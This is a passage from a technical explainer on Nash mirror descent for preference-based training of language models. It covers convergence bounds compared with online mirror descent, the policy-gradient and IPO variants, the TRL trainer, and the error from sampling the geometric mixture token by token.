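In the running example with ητ = 1/2, Nash-MD's fixed point is about (0.659, 0.212, 0.129), compared with (0.646, 0.218, 0.136) for the equilibrium. The KL divergence between them is about 0.0004, while the theorem's floor is 16. Halving the step size reduces the divergence to about 0.0001. For small steps, the bias in the log-probabilities is proportional to η and the divergence grows with the square of that bias, so the divergence shrinks in proportion to η², faster than the theorem's floor, which is proportional to η.

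The bias disappears when the choice of opponent does not affect how responses compare. This happens if P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + f(y) − f(y') for some score f, because changing the opponent then shifts every response's win rate by the same amount. The bias also disappears if μ is already the equilibrium.

The mixture at the fixed point has a simple interpretation. Taking the weighted average of log π and log μ gives

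m(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((1 − ητ) P(y ≻ m)/τ).

This is the equilibrium equation for a game with regularization strength τ/(1 − ητ). With a constant step size, the Nash-MD mixture therefore converges to the exact equilibrium of a more strongly regularized game, and the policy converges to the best reply to that equilibrium at the original strength τ. When ητ = 1/2, the stronger game has regularization 2τ. In the example, the mixture is (0.632, 0.254, 0.114), slightly closer to μ than π* is.

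Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, observe that Nash-MD is itself a form of self-play, in which the mixture takes the place of the current policy. With a constant step the correspondence is exact. Substituting one update into the next mixture gives

log m_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log m_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η(1 − ητ) P(y ≻ m_t) + constant.

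This is an OMD update with step size η(1 − ητ) and regularization strength τ/(1 − ητ). The mixtures therefore follow OMD on the more strongly regularized game, so any convergence result for OMD also applies to constant-step Nash-MD.

### How the guarantee compares with that of online mirror descent

Munos and colleagues present last-iterate convergence as an advantage of Nash-MD over the usual analysis of OMD. That analysis concerns regret, the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. For any sequence of convex losses satisfying standard bounds, OMD with suitable step sizes has average regret of order 1/√T after T steps. When both players in a constant-sum game have low average regret, their average policies are close to an equilibrium, but the regret bound alone doesn't guarantee that their last policies are.

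In the regularized preference game, however, a short argument shows that OMD's last policy converges too. Recall that each OMD update is a mirror step from π_t with the score

g_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − τ log(π_t(y)/μ(y)).

Averaging this score under π_t and under π* and taking the difference gives

Σ_y (π_t(y) − π*(y)) g_t(y) = 1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π*, π_t).

The right side is at most −τ KL(π*, π_t) by the equilibrium property. The linearized penalty therefore provides the contraction that comes from the mixture in Nash-MD's proof. The remaining step is to bound the error from variation in the scores, which now include a log-ratio as well as a win rate.

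If training starts at μ, this log-ratio cannot become very large. Like Nash-MD, OMD builds up log(π_t(y)/μ(y)) as a discounted sum of win rates, with weights that add up to at most 1/τ. The difference between its largest and smallest values is therefore at most 1/τ. After multiplication by τ it contributes at most 1 to the range of the scores, and the win rate contributes at most 1 more. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the error by η²/2, so that

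KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + η²/2.

With the same step-size schedule, OMD's last policy satisfies KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 2/(τ²(T + 1)). Like the bound for Nash-MD, this bound does not contain μ_min. It is lower than the original theorem's bound of 8/(τ²(T + 1)), but it is four times the bound that Hoeffding's lemma gives for Nash-MD. The KL penalty makes the last policy converge, while playing against the mixture keeps the scores between 0 and 1 and simplifies the proof.

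Published results for OMD reach similar conclusions by different routes. Lang and colleagues study conversations of H turns, in which a rater compares two complete conversations. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), applies the OMD update at every turn. In the last iterate it satisfies

KL(π*, π_t) ≤ (32H/(t + 1)) · max{1/τ², H² log² μ_min},

where KL compares the distributions over whole conversations.

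Munos and colleagues describe this result's convergence speed as depending on the inverse of μ_min. The bound depends on μ_min only through log² μ_min, but that can still be large for a language model. Suppose a single-turn response has 100 tokens and the least likely token at every position has probability 10^(−6). Then μ_min is at most 10^(−600), and log² μ_min is about 1.9 million, compared with 1/τ² = 15,625 at τ = 0.008. The MTPO bound is then about 490 times the original Nash-MD bound.

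This dependence comes from an upper bound on the log-ratio to the reference policy. In the single-turn game, the discounted-sum argument avoids it. With several turns, the value of a response also includes the penalties at later turns, and Lang and colleagues' bound for a Nash-MD version of their algorithm also contains log² μ_min, with a constant of 8 instead of 32.

Lang and colleagues also compared the two versions in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. A language model acting as judge preferred the Nash-MD version in 56.1% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the mixture produces more varied conversations and therefore more informative comparisons. The experiment used neural-network versions of the algorithms, so it does not test the theorems directly.

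A stronger guarantee for OMD comes from Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They prove that with a constant step size of at most 4τ/(1 + 4τ²), exact mirror descent satisfies

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t),

with no error term and no dependence on μ_min. The main difficulty in the proof is that each update uses win rates against π_t, although the opponent will have moved to π_{t+1} by the end of the step. The resulting error depends on how far the policy moves. If η is small enough relative to τ, the penalty terms cancel this error completely.

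At τ = 0.25, the largest allowed step is 0.8, so each update removes at least 20% of the divergence. At τ = 0.008, the largest step is about 0.032, and each update removes at least 0.026%. Even at that rate, the divergence falls from 62.5 to 0.01 within about 34,000 updates, whereas the Nash-MD theorem requires 12.5 million for the same accuracy. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* also proves that mirror descent converges geometrically for this game. Its rate depends on how far the preferences are from a simple difference of scores, and choosing the right step requires knowing that distance.

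Because the mixtures in constant-step Nash-MD follow an OMD update, Nan and colleagues' result applies to them. Substituting the adjusted step size and regularization strength reduces their condition to η(1 − ητ) ≤ 4τ. When τ is at least 0.25, this holds for every step size with ητ below 1, whereas OMD is limited to η ≤ 0.8 at τ = 0.25. Nash-MD's guarantee therefore allows larger steps, but its fixed point is biased. This also explains why, in simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD approached a limit at a geometric rate but stopped short of the equilibrium.

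These results seem to conflict with the comparison table in Zhou and colleagues' paper, which lists OMD as having only average-iterate convergence. That label matches the classical regret analysis, which does not use the special structure of this game. The same table lists Iterative Nash Policy Optimization as having last-iterate convergence, although Zhou and colleagues call that method a minor modification of OMD. The paper *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* proves a last-iterate rate of order 1/T for OMD.

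Zhou and colleagues object that this theorem assumes the policies stay close to the reference policy, and that nobody has verified the assumption. For exact tabular updates that start at μ, the discounted-sum argument limits how far the policies can move from the reference, since no log-ratio can exceed 1/τ in absolute value. The table's label is therefore too pessimistic for OMD on the regularized game. It is still a fair warning for the game without a penalty, and for steps too large for the penalty to control.

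### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 applies to an idealized algorithm that can adjust the probability of every response separately, solve each maximization exactly, form the exact mixture over complete responses, and compute the exact win rate of every response against that mixture.

A neural network violates the assumption that each response's probability can be set separately, because changing its parameters to favor one response also changes the probabilities of others. The regularized payoff is concave in the policy but generally not in the network's parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that global convergence then requires further assumptions about the network. Under such assumptions, they prove last-iterate convergence for a self-play gradient method. One of the assumptions is that τ is large enough relative to constants describing how the policy depends on its parameters.

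For a tabular policy, the maximization is easy to solve exactly because the solution has an explicit formula. A developer training a network usually takes a few gradient steps toward the solution instead, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the errors accumulate. Suppose every update adds an extra error ε to the divergence in the theorem's recursion. With a constant step size, this raises the floor by ε/(ητ). With the theorem's shrinking step sizes, the contraction weakens over time while the errors stay the same size, and their contribution to the bound eventually grows like εt/3. Shrinking the step size therefore helps only if the optimization also becomes more accurate.

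The mixture must also be exact for the KL terms to cancel. A language model generates one token at a time, and mixing its token probabilities with those of μ does not in general produce the geometric mixture of complete responses. Munos and colleagues use the token-level version in their experiments and leave studying the difference to future work.

The theorem assumes exact win rates partly for convenience. Suppose that at each update we replaced every P(y ≻ m_t) with the result of one comparison between y and a response drawn from m_t, scored 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. These scores are correct on average and still lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem's inequality still holds for the expected divergence. Random disagreement among raters therefore doesn't fundamentally prevent convergence. A systematic error in the preference model is more serious, because the algorithm then converges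 to the equilibrium of the wrong preferences.

The harder requirement is a score for every response, because in practice the developer sees comparisons only for responses that some policy has generated. The equilibrium can raise a response's probability relative to μ by a factor of up to exp(1/τ), so a response that μ almost never produces may be important at equilibrium.

Nan and colleagues prove that this can make the training method of *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, which learns from sampled responses, fail. They construct a game in which the method's exploitability stays above a fixed constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, unless the number of samples exceeds a multiple of δ exp(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.008, the exponential is about 4 × 10^13. The exact mirror-descent update behind the method would converge in the same game because it also uses the win rates of unsampled responses.

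## How is Nash-MD turned into training for a neural network?

A language model's response probabilities all depend on one shared set of parameters, θ, so Munos and colleagues replaced the exact tabular update with a policy gradient method called Nash-MD-PG. It uses sampled responses to adjust θ in small steps that improve the network's payoff against the geometric mixture.

### The training step

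Each step starts with a randomly chosen prompt. The current policy π_θ writes one response, y, and an opponent writes another, y'. In Nash-MD-PG the opponent is the geometric mixture m of π_θ and μ, with weight β on μ. The preference model estimates P(y ≻ y'), and the optimizer moves θ in the direction

∇ log π_θ(y) · [P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π_θ(y)/μ(y))],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. In practice, a developer averages this over a batch of prompts.

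∇ log π_θ(y) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. The number in brackets scales the step, and a negative number reverses it. In the running example, with π = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and τ = 0.25, suppose the policy writes y3 and the opponent writes y1. Since y3 beats y1 two-thirds of the time, the preference contributes 0.167 after subtracting 1/2. But the policy produces y3 five times as often as μ does, which subtracts 0.25 × log 5 = 0.402. The total is −0.236, so the step makes y3 less likely even though it usually beats y1.

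On average, these steps follow the gradient of the regularized payoff against m. The win rate is Σ_y π_θ(y) P(y ≻ m), and ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y), so its gradient is the average of ∇ log π_θ(y) P(y ≻ m) over responses drawn from the policy. Comparing y with one response from m gives an unbiased estimate of P(y ≻ m). Differentiating the KL divergence gives the average of ∇ log π_θ(y) log(π_θ(y)/μ(y)), plus the average of ∇ log π_θ(y) alone. The last average is zero, because

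Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Subtracting 1/2 does not change the expected gradient because, by the same identity, any constant that does not depend on y contributes zero. Subtracting a well-chosen constant, called a baseline, does reduce the noise. Without it, every preference score is positive, so the preference term pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including bad ones, and the correct direction emerges only after averaging many samples. In the three-rater cycle, subtracting 1/2 changes scores between 1/3 and 2/3 into scores between −1/6 and 1/6. Many policy-gradient methods train a second network to predict a suitable baseline, but 1/2 is a natural choice here because it is every policy's win rate against itself.

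The log-ratio in the penalty is a sum over the tokens of the response. Munos and colleagues note that the gradient for each token needs only the terms from that token onward, because a token cannot affect the log-ratios of the tokens before it. Dropping the earlier terms further reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

### Why the opponent is frozen

The mixture also depends on θ, but the update ignores this dependence by using a stop-gradient, which treats the opponent's parameters as constants when taking derivatives. The opponent still changes along with the policy at the next step.

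Without the stop-gradient, the method could fail. If β = 0, the opponent is the policy itself, so P(π_θ ≻ π_θ) is 1/2 for every θ. The penalties also cancel, so the regularized payoff is constant and its full gradient is zero. With β between 0 and 1, the full gradient would not vanish, but training could raise the payoff by making the policy's own mixture easier to beat. Freezing the opponent gives the gradient a player should follow, since a player controls only its own policy.

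### A preference model or human raters

The update does not require a learned preference model. If raters are available during training, a developer can show y and y' to a rater and replace P(y ≻ y') with 1 if the rater prefers y or 0 if the rater prefers y'. This avoids the systematic errors of a learned model.

Direct comparisons by raters are noisier than a learned preference model. If 60% of raters prefer y, an accurate preference model contributes 0.1 every time after the baseline is subtracted, while a single rater contributes either 0.5 or −0.5, which averages 0.1. Direct comparisons are also expensive, since raters must respond as soon as the language model has generated each pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a default run of 30,000 steps with 32 prompts each, or 960,000 comparisons.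 The training set for its preference model contained 92,820. A preference model trained on a modest number of human judgments can be used in many training runs, and both research groups used one.

### How the neural version differs from the tabular one

Tabular Nash-MD finds the exact maximizer of η P(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π, m_t), then computes a new mixture. Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step before updating the mixture, and it penalizes divergence from μ instead of from the mixture. Munos and colleagues show that changing the penalty does not affect that single step.

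Let θ_t be the current parameters, and freeze the mixture m at its current value. The identity for geometric mixtures gives

KL(π_θ, m) = (1 − β) KL(π_θ, π_t) + β KL(π_θ, μ) + log Z_t.

The last term is constant. The divergence KL(π_θ, π_t) reaches its minimum, zero, at θ = θ_t, so its gradient there is zero. Therefore, at θ = θ_t,

∇ KL(π_θ, m) = β ∇ KL(π_θ, μ).

In the tabular algorithm β = ητ. The gradient of the inner objective at its starting point is then

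η ∇P(π_θ ≻ m) − ητ ∇KL(π_θ, μ),

which is η times the expected Nash-MD-PG direction. Nash-MD-PG therefore takes the first step of the inner maximization that tabular Nash-MD carries out in full.

The identity holds only for that first step. Once θ has moved, KL(π_θ, π_t) is positive and its gradient pulls the policy back toward π_t. Munos and colleagues describe a more faithful variant that takes several gradient steps against a frozen mixture before updating it. That variant needs the penalty toward the mixture. With β KL(π_θ, μ) instead, no term would keep the policy near π_t, and the exact maximizer would be the best reply to m, whereas tabular Nash-MD moves only a fraction ητ of the way to that reply in log-probabilities.

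The identity also requires the exact mixture over complete responses. Mixing a language model's probabilities token by token makes the normalizing factor vary with the response, which adds a term to ∇KL(π_θ, m). Nash-MD-PG avoids calculating that term by penalizing divergence from μ directly.

Nor does the identity carry the convergence theorem over to neural networks. The theorem describes the exact maximizer, and one gradient step can end somewhere quite different. To see how, give each of n responses its own adjustable logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. Define the score

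s(y) = P(y ≻ m) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)).

A tabular Nash-MD update adds η s(y) to the logit of each response y. A policy-gradient step with learning rate α adds α π(y)(s(y) − s̄), where s̄ is the average score under the policy. The factor π(y) makes the logits of rare responses change slowly, even if their scores are high.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
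| Score s(y) | 0.289 | −0.024 | −0.393 |
| Logit change in tabular Nash-MD, divided by η | 0.289 | −0.024 | −0.393 |
| Logit change in a policy-gradient step, divided by α | 0.087 | 0.037 | −0.124 |

The policy depends only on the differences between logits. The tabular update raises y1 relative to y2 by nearly as much as it raises y2 relative to y3. The policy-gradient step raises y2 relative to y3 by about three times as much as it raises y1 relative to y2, because the policy seldom produces y1. Munos and colleagues mention two other policy-gradient methods: proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update moves the policy, and neural replicator dynamics, which removes the factor π(y) from the logit update.

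In tabular Nash-MD, η and τ determine the mixture parameter β, but in Nash-MD-PG a developer chooses β, τ and the learning rate independently. Any positive β still corresponds to a tabular step size, η = β/τ, which is 15.6 for β = 0.125 and τ = 0.008, two values from the original experiments. One tabular update of that size could change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of millions through the win rates alone. The learning rate keeps the neural update much smaller, so the two algorithms can produce very different policies during training even when they would settle on the same one.

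### From self-play to a fixed opponent

At β = 0 the mixture is the current policy, and Nash-MD-PG becomes self-play, in which the policy tries to beat a frozen copy of itself. At β = 1 the mixture is μ. The opponent then never changes, and the policy climbs toward the best reply to μ,

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ).

This is RLHF with each response's win rate against μ as its reward. Training is no longer a game between policies, and another policy may be able to exploit the trained one.

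For values in between, the average gradient of a tabular policy is zero when s(y) is the same for every response. This condition is the fixed-point equation of constant-step tabular Nash-MD with ητ = β, so training settles on the same biased policy. In the running example, the bias grows steadily with β:

| β | Fixed point over y1, y2, y3 |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play, equal to π*) | (0.646, 0.218, 0.136) |
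| 0.125 | (0.650, 0.216, 0.134) |
| 0.5 | (0.659, 0.212, 0.129) |
| 1 (best reply to μ) | (0.670, 0.210, 0.119) |

The differences are small here partly because τ is large. At τ = 0.008, the best reply depends much more on the opponent. If switching opponents widens the gap between two responses' win rates by one percentage point, the ratio of their probabilities in the best reply changes by a factor of exp(0.01/0.008), or about 3.5.

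As future work, Munos and colleagues propose letting β decay to zero to bring the neural version closer to the theory. In their theorem, the mixture weight is ητ = 2/(t + 2), which falls to 0.125 at t = 14 and to about 0.0002 at t = 10,000. This schedule could not be copied directly, because each tabular update solves a whole maximization problem and a gradient step does not. A network would presumably need a slower decay.

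Self-play (β = 0) already has the right fixed point, so a positive β needs another justification. Munos and colleagues argue that self-play may cycle, even in tabular form, but this is too pessimistic for the regularized game, where OMD's last policy converges. The argument for a positive β in neural networks therefore rests mainly on experiments, in which small positive values did better than self-play.

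### Learning the same policy by regression

Nash-MD-PG uses each comparison to adjust the probability of only one of the two responses. An alternative method adjusts both by treating the problem as regression. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and others introduced in 2023 for training on a fixed dataset of comparisons.

For two responses, define

D(y, y') = log(π_θ(y)/μ(y)) − log(π_θ(y')/μ(y')).

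This measures how much the policy has raised y relative to y', compared with the reference policy. If a rater prefers y, IPO minimizes the squared difference between D(y, y') and 1/(2τ). If the rater prefers y', the target is −1/(2τ). Averaging over raters gives, up to a constant, the loss

(D(y, y') − (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ)².

IPO thus pushes the relative log-probability of two responses toward a value proportional to the strength of the preference between them. This is not always possible for every pair at once. In the three-rater cycle with τ = 0.25, the targets for D(y1, y2), D(y2, y3) and D(y3, y1) are all 2/3, but these three quantities must sum to zero.

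Regression finds a compromise. If both responses in each pair come from a distribution ρ, the best fit satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ρ)/τ),

which is the best reply to ρ in the regularized game. With a fixed dataset, ρ does not change and IPO is ordinary supervised learning. Calandriello and colleagues replaced ρ with the current policy, so that the network generates new pairs throughout training. In the resulting method, online IPO, the policy stops changing only when it is the best reply to itself, and the only such policy is π*.

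Calandriello and colleagues also proved that the expected step of online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play step. By symmetry, the two responses contribute equally to the gradient of the loss, so we can keep only the contribution of y and double it. Averaging over y' then turns P(y ≻ y') into P(y ≻ π_θ). The average of log(π_θ(y')/μ(y')) is a constant, which disappears by the same identity as the baseline. This leaves a positive multiple of the Nash-MD-PG gradient with β = 0.

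The two methods therefore have the same average direction but different noise. Using both responses can give a less noisy estimate from the same number of comparisons, although Calandriello and colleagues prove this only under a condition. Their implementation also removes the noise of random labels by averaging the losses for the two possible outcomes, using the preference model's probabilities P(y ≻ y') and 1 − P(y ≻ y') as weights.

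The same paper introduces IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the geometric mixture m instead of from the current policy. Its fixed point is the best reply to m, exactly as in Nash-MD-PG with the same β. Away from that point the two methods move differently, because Nash-MD-PG weights each response by its probability under π_θ, while IPO-MD weights it by its probability under m. The expected step of IPO-MD is proportional to the average, over responses y drawn from m, of

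∇ log π_θ(y) · [P(y ≻ m) − 1/2 − τ log(π_θ(y)/μ(y)) + τc],

where c is the average of log(π_θ(y)/μ(y)) under m. The formula in Calandriello and colleagues' proposition omits the constants 1/2 and c. This is harmless when β = 0, but for β > 0 the average of ∇ log π_θ(y) under m is usually not zero, and without the constants the expression would not vanish at the fixed point.

In a summarization test judged by a language model, online IPO and IPO-MD both beat Nash-MD-PG in about 61–62% of comparisons and were statistically indistinguishable from each other.

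This connection to the game depends on the squared loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which IPO was meant to improve on, uses a logistic loss. Suppose there are only two responses and 90% of raters prefer the first. At the regularized equilibrium, the log-ratio D(y1, y2) is (0.9 − 0.5)/τ = 0.4/τ. Online DPO settles at log(0.9/0.1)/τ, or about 2.2/τ, which favors the first response far more strongly for the same τ. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the two solutions agree only if raters are evenly split. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a fixed point of online DPO.

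### An exact Nash-MD step without an inner loop

Regression can also reproduce the tabular Nash-MD update. Zhou and colleagues derived a version of their algorithm, EGPO, that needs just one gradient step on an online IPO loss, which avoids the errors of an inexact inner maximization. They extended the idea to other algorithms, including Nash-MD.

To see how this works for Nash-MD, draw two responses y and y' from a sampling distribution ρ, freeze the mixture m, and minimize the average of

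(D(y, y') − (P(y ≻ m) − P(y' ≻ m))/τ)².

The sampling distribution and the opponent are now separate choices. A developer could draw a third response from m and compare both y and y' with it, which gives an unbiased estimate of the target.

For a tabular policy, the derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of y is

4ρ(y) [h(y) − h̄], where h(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)) − P(y ≻ m)/τ,

and h̄ is the average of h under ρ. Suppose ρ is uniform over n responses and the learning rate is nητ/4. One gradient step then subtracts ητ h(y) from each logit, up to a shared constant, so that

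log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ m_t) + constant.

This is exactly the Nash-MD update. One step is enough because uniform sampling removes the factor π(y) that slowed updates to rare responses in the policy gradient.

Other choices of ρ and opponent recover the methods discussed so far, as far as their expected gradients are concerned.

| Source of the two responses | Opponent in the target | Resulting method |
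|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Current policy | Self-play, online IPO |
| Current policy | Geometric mixture | Nash-MD-PG |
| Geometric mixture | Geometric mixture | IPO-MD |
| Uniform distribution | Current policy | Tabular OMD |
| Uniform distribution | Geometric mixture | Tabular Nash-MD |

For tabular policies that give every response a positive probability, the opponent determines the fixed point, and the sampling distribution affects only the path and speed of training. Nash-MD-PG, IPO-MD and tabular Nash-MD therefore share a fixed point when β = ητ.

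The exact equivalence does not hold for a language model, because its parameters affect many responses at once. Sampling uniformly from all strings of tokens would also produce almost nothing but gibberish. Drawing the pairs from a language model solves that second problem, but rare responses then receive little weight again.

### The open-source trainer

Developers can run Nash-MD with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. Daniele Calandriello, a co-author of the original paper, contributed to its Nash-MD trainer. The trainer needs only a dataset of prompts, because it generates both responses itself. In the example on its documentation page, *Nash-MD Trainer*, training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters takes about three hours on eight GPUs.

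In the 2025 version of that page, a developer can compare responses with either a judge, which evaluates both together, or a reward model, which scores each one separately. By August 2026 the trainer had moved to the library's experimental package, and its documented interface accepted a reward model but no judge. Because the trainer converts the two scores into a preference probability, it can no longer handle the cyclic preferences for which Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD. A developer who wants to use a general preference model has to modify the trainer or use an older version.

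The setting names can also cause confusion. In TRL, `beta` is the weight on the KL penalty, called τ here, and `mixture_coef` controls the geometric mixture. The default for `mixture_coef` is 0.5, well above the 0.125 that worked best in the original experiments. The documentation does not specify whether the coefficient is the weight on the reference model or on the trained model. The two weights are equal at 0.5, but anyone choosing another value would need to check the code. The setting also accepts a list with one value per epoch, so a developer can make the mixture weight decay toward zero, as Munos and colleagues suggested.

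The move to the experimental package also affects maintenance. In its *TRL v1.0* announcement, Hugging Face promises versioned, predictable changes only for the library's stable core. On its *Experimental* page, it says it may change or remove anything in the experimental package in any release without warning, and advises against using it in production. Anyone who wants to reproduce a Nash-MD result with TRL should therefore record the exact library version.

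## How is a response sampled from the geometric mixture?

Each Nash-MD-PG step uses a response sampled from the opponent, the geometric mixture m of the current policy π and the reference policy μ, with weight β on μ. Ordinary token-by-token generation cannot sample from m exactly, so Munos and colleagues approximated it by mixing the two models' predictions at each token.

### Why exact sampling is hard

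A language model builds a response by repeatedly choosing the next token. Write π(v | h) for the probability that π gives to token v after the text h. The probability of a complete response is the product of these factors, so a developer can run both models over any finished response y and compute π(y)^(1 − β) μ(y)^β. To turn that number into a probability, the developer must divide it by

Z = Σ_y π(y)^(1 − β) μ(y)^β,

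which sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens.

Tossing a weighted coin to choose which model writes the whole response would avoid the sum, but it produces the arithmetic mixture instead.

Generating from m one token at a time runs into the same sum. Let F(h) be the total of π(c | h)^(1 − β) μ(c | h)^β over every way c of completing the text h. The probability of the next token under the exact mixture is then

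m(v | h) = π(v | h)^(1 − β) μ(v | h)^β F(hv) / F(h),

where hv is h followed by v. F(h) measures how well the two models agree about the rest of the response. It is 1 if they agree completely and approaches zero as their predictions diverge. The exact mixture therefore tends to avoid tokens after which the models disagree. Computing F is as hard as computing Z, which is simply F before the first token.

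### Mixing one token at a time

Munos and colleagues leave F out. At each token they run both models on the text so far and average the two sets of logits, with weight 1 − β on the current policy's and β on the reference policy's. They apply a softmax, which turns the averages into probabilities, then sample a token, append it and repeat. Calling the result m̃,

m̃(v | h) = π(v | h)^(1 − β) μ(v | h)^β / z(h),

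where z(h) is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same approximation for a different purpose, to try out different regularization strengths on a trained model without retraining it.

Each prefix has its own normalizer z(h), while the exact mixture has a single normalizer for all responses. Multiplying the token probabilities together shows how the two are related:

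m(y) = m̃(y) · w(y) / Z, where w(y) is the product of z(h) over all the prefixes h of y.

The token-level mixture is exact only if w(y) is the same for every response it can produce. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* that the geometric mixture does not split into token-level mixtures.

The same problem arises with a single model in power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power and rescales. Applying the power at each token instead is the same as changing the sampling temperature. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two distributions differ unless the product of the per-token normalizers is constant across responses. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the missing factor, which depends on future completions and corresponds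 to F.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either a or b, and β = 1/2. Under both the current policy and the reference policy, the first token is equally likely to be a or b. If it is b, the second token is also equally likely to be a or b under both policies. If it is a, the second token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1 under the current policy, and these probabilities are reversed under the reference policy.

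| Response | π | μ | Exact mixture | Token-level mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The exact mixture weights each response y by the square root of π(y)μ(y), which is 0.15 for each response that starts with a and 0.25 for each that starts with b. These weights sum to Z = 0.8, so a response sampled from the exact mixture starts with a with probability 0.30/0.80 = 0.375.

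The token-level mixture chooses *a* as the first token half the time, because the models agree on the first token and the method doesn't account for the second when choosing it. After *a*, each of the two possible second tokens has weight √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. These weights sum to z(a) = 0.6, and the softmax rescales them to 0.5 each, which removes the effect of the models' disagreement on the total. In this example, the token-level mixture is identical to the arithmetic mixture, so it lacks the property that made the geometric mixture attractive as an opponent.

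The error can grow with the number of tokens on which the models disagree. Suppose that after the first token *a*, the models disagree in the same way on each of the next *k* tokens, while after *b* they always agree. The token-level mixture still chooses *a* first with probability 1/2, but the exact mixture does so less often as *k* grows.

| Later tokens on which the models disagree | Exact probability of a, β = 0.5 | Exact probability of a, β = 0.125 |
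|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.449 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.115 |

The smaller weight β on the reference policy worked best in the original experiments, and it also reduces the sampling error. At β = 0, both mixtures are the current policy, so letting β decay to zero during training would remove the sampling error along with the bias in the fixed point.

### How large is the error in practice?

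Nobody appears to have measured the difference between the two mixtures for Nash-MD, but the formulas above give a bound. Each z(h) is at most 1, by Hölder's inequality, so m̃(y) is at least Z m(y) for every response y. Any response's win rates against m̃ and m therefore differ by at most 1 − Z, which is 0.2 in the two-token example.

Z is hard to compute, but it is at least exp(−β KL(π, μ)). This is because −log Z is the minimum of (1 − β) KL(q, π) + β KL(q, μ) over all policies q, and choosing q = π gives β KL(π, μ). With β = 0.125 and a divergence of 1, win rates can differ by at most 12 percentage points. With a divergence of 10, the limit is 71 points, which is too loose to be of much use. Training starts with π = μ, where the error is zero, and the guarantee weakens as π moves away from μ.

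A developer could get a better estimate of the error from the sampler, which can compute every z(h) as it generates a response. For small errors, KL(m̃, m) is about half the variance of log w(y) across sampled responses. In the two-token example, this gives 0.033, and the exact value is 0.032. The error therefore depends on how much the models' total disagreement varies from one response to another. If the total were the same for every response, the token-level mixture would be exact, however large the disagreement was.

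*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement on real language models. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were likely under both. They generated 200 completions and scored each one twice, first by multiplying the two probabilities of the complete text, then by multiplying and renormalizing the probabilities at every token. As a check, they measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to each completion after "My favorite physicist and author is".

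Scores for complete texts had a correlation of 0.958 with this check, compared with 0.090 for token-level scores. Token-level mixing gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." because generic opening words are likely under both prompts even when the finished sentence is not.

This is probably a harsher case than Nash-MD sampling. The two prompts call for different things, whereas a policy in training starts as a copy of its reference and is penalized for moving away from it. Chan and colleagues also multiplied the full probabilities, while a geometric mixture first raises them to exponents that sum to 1. The mechanism is the same, though, so it would be reasonable to check a Nash-MD opponent for a bias toward bland openings.

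The token-level mixture m̃ is a valid policy, so Nash-MD-PG can still compare responses against it, even though it differs from the exact mixture m. If training settles, a tabular policy settles on the best reply to m̃ instead of the best reply to m. However, the cancellation in the convergence proof no longer holds, so neither does the result that the mixture is the equilibrium of a more strongly regularized game.

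We can also keep token-level mixing and change the update to match. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* describes a Nash-MD version of its multi-turn algorithm that forms a separate geometric mixture at every turn, each with its own normalizer, and proves that this version still converges to the regularized equilibrium. If we treat each token as a turn, these are exactly the token-level mixtures. The update scores each possible token by the expected result when both players continue with the mixture, including the KL penalties on later tokens. The scores therefore include the information about later tokens that the sampler leaves out. Nash-MD-PG doesn't do this, since it completes its own response with π instead of the mixture and takes only one gradient step.

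### What sampling costs

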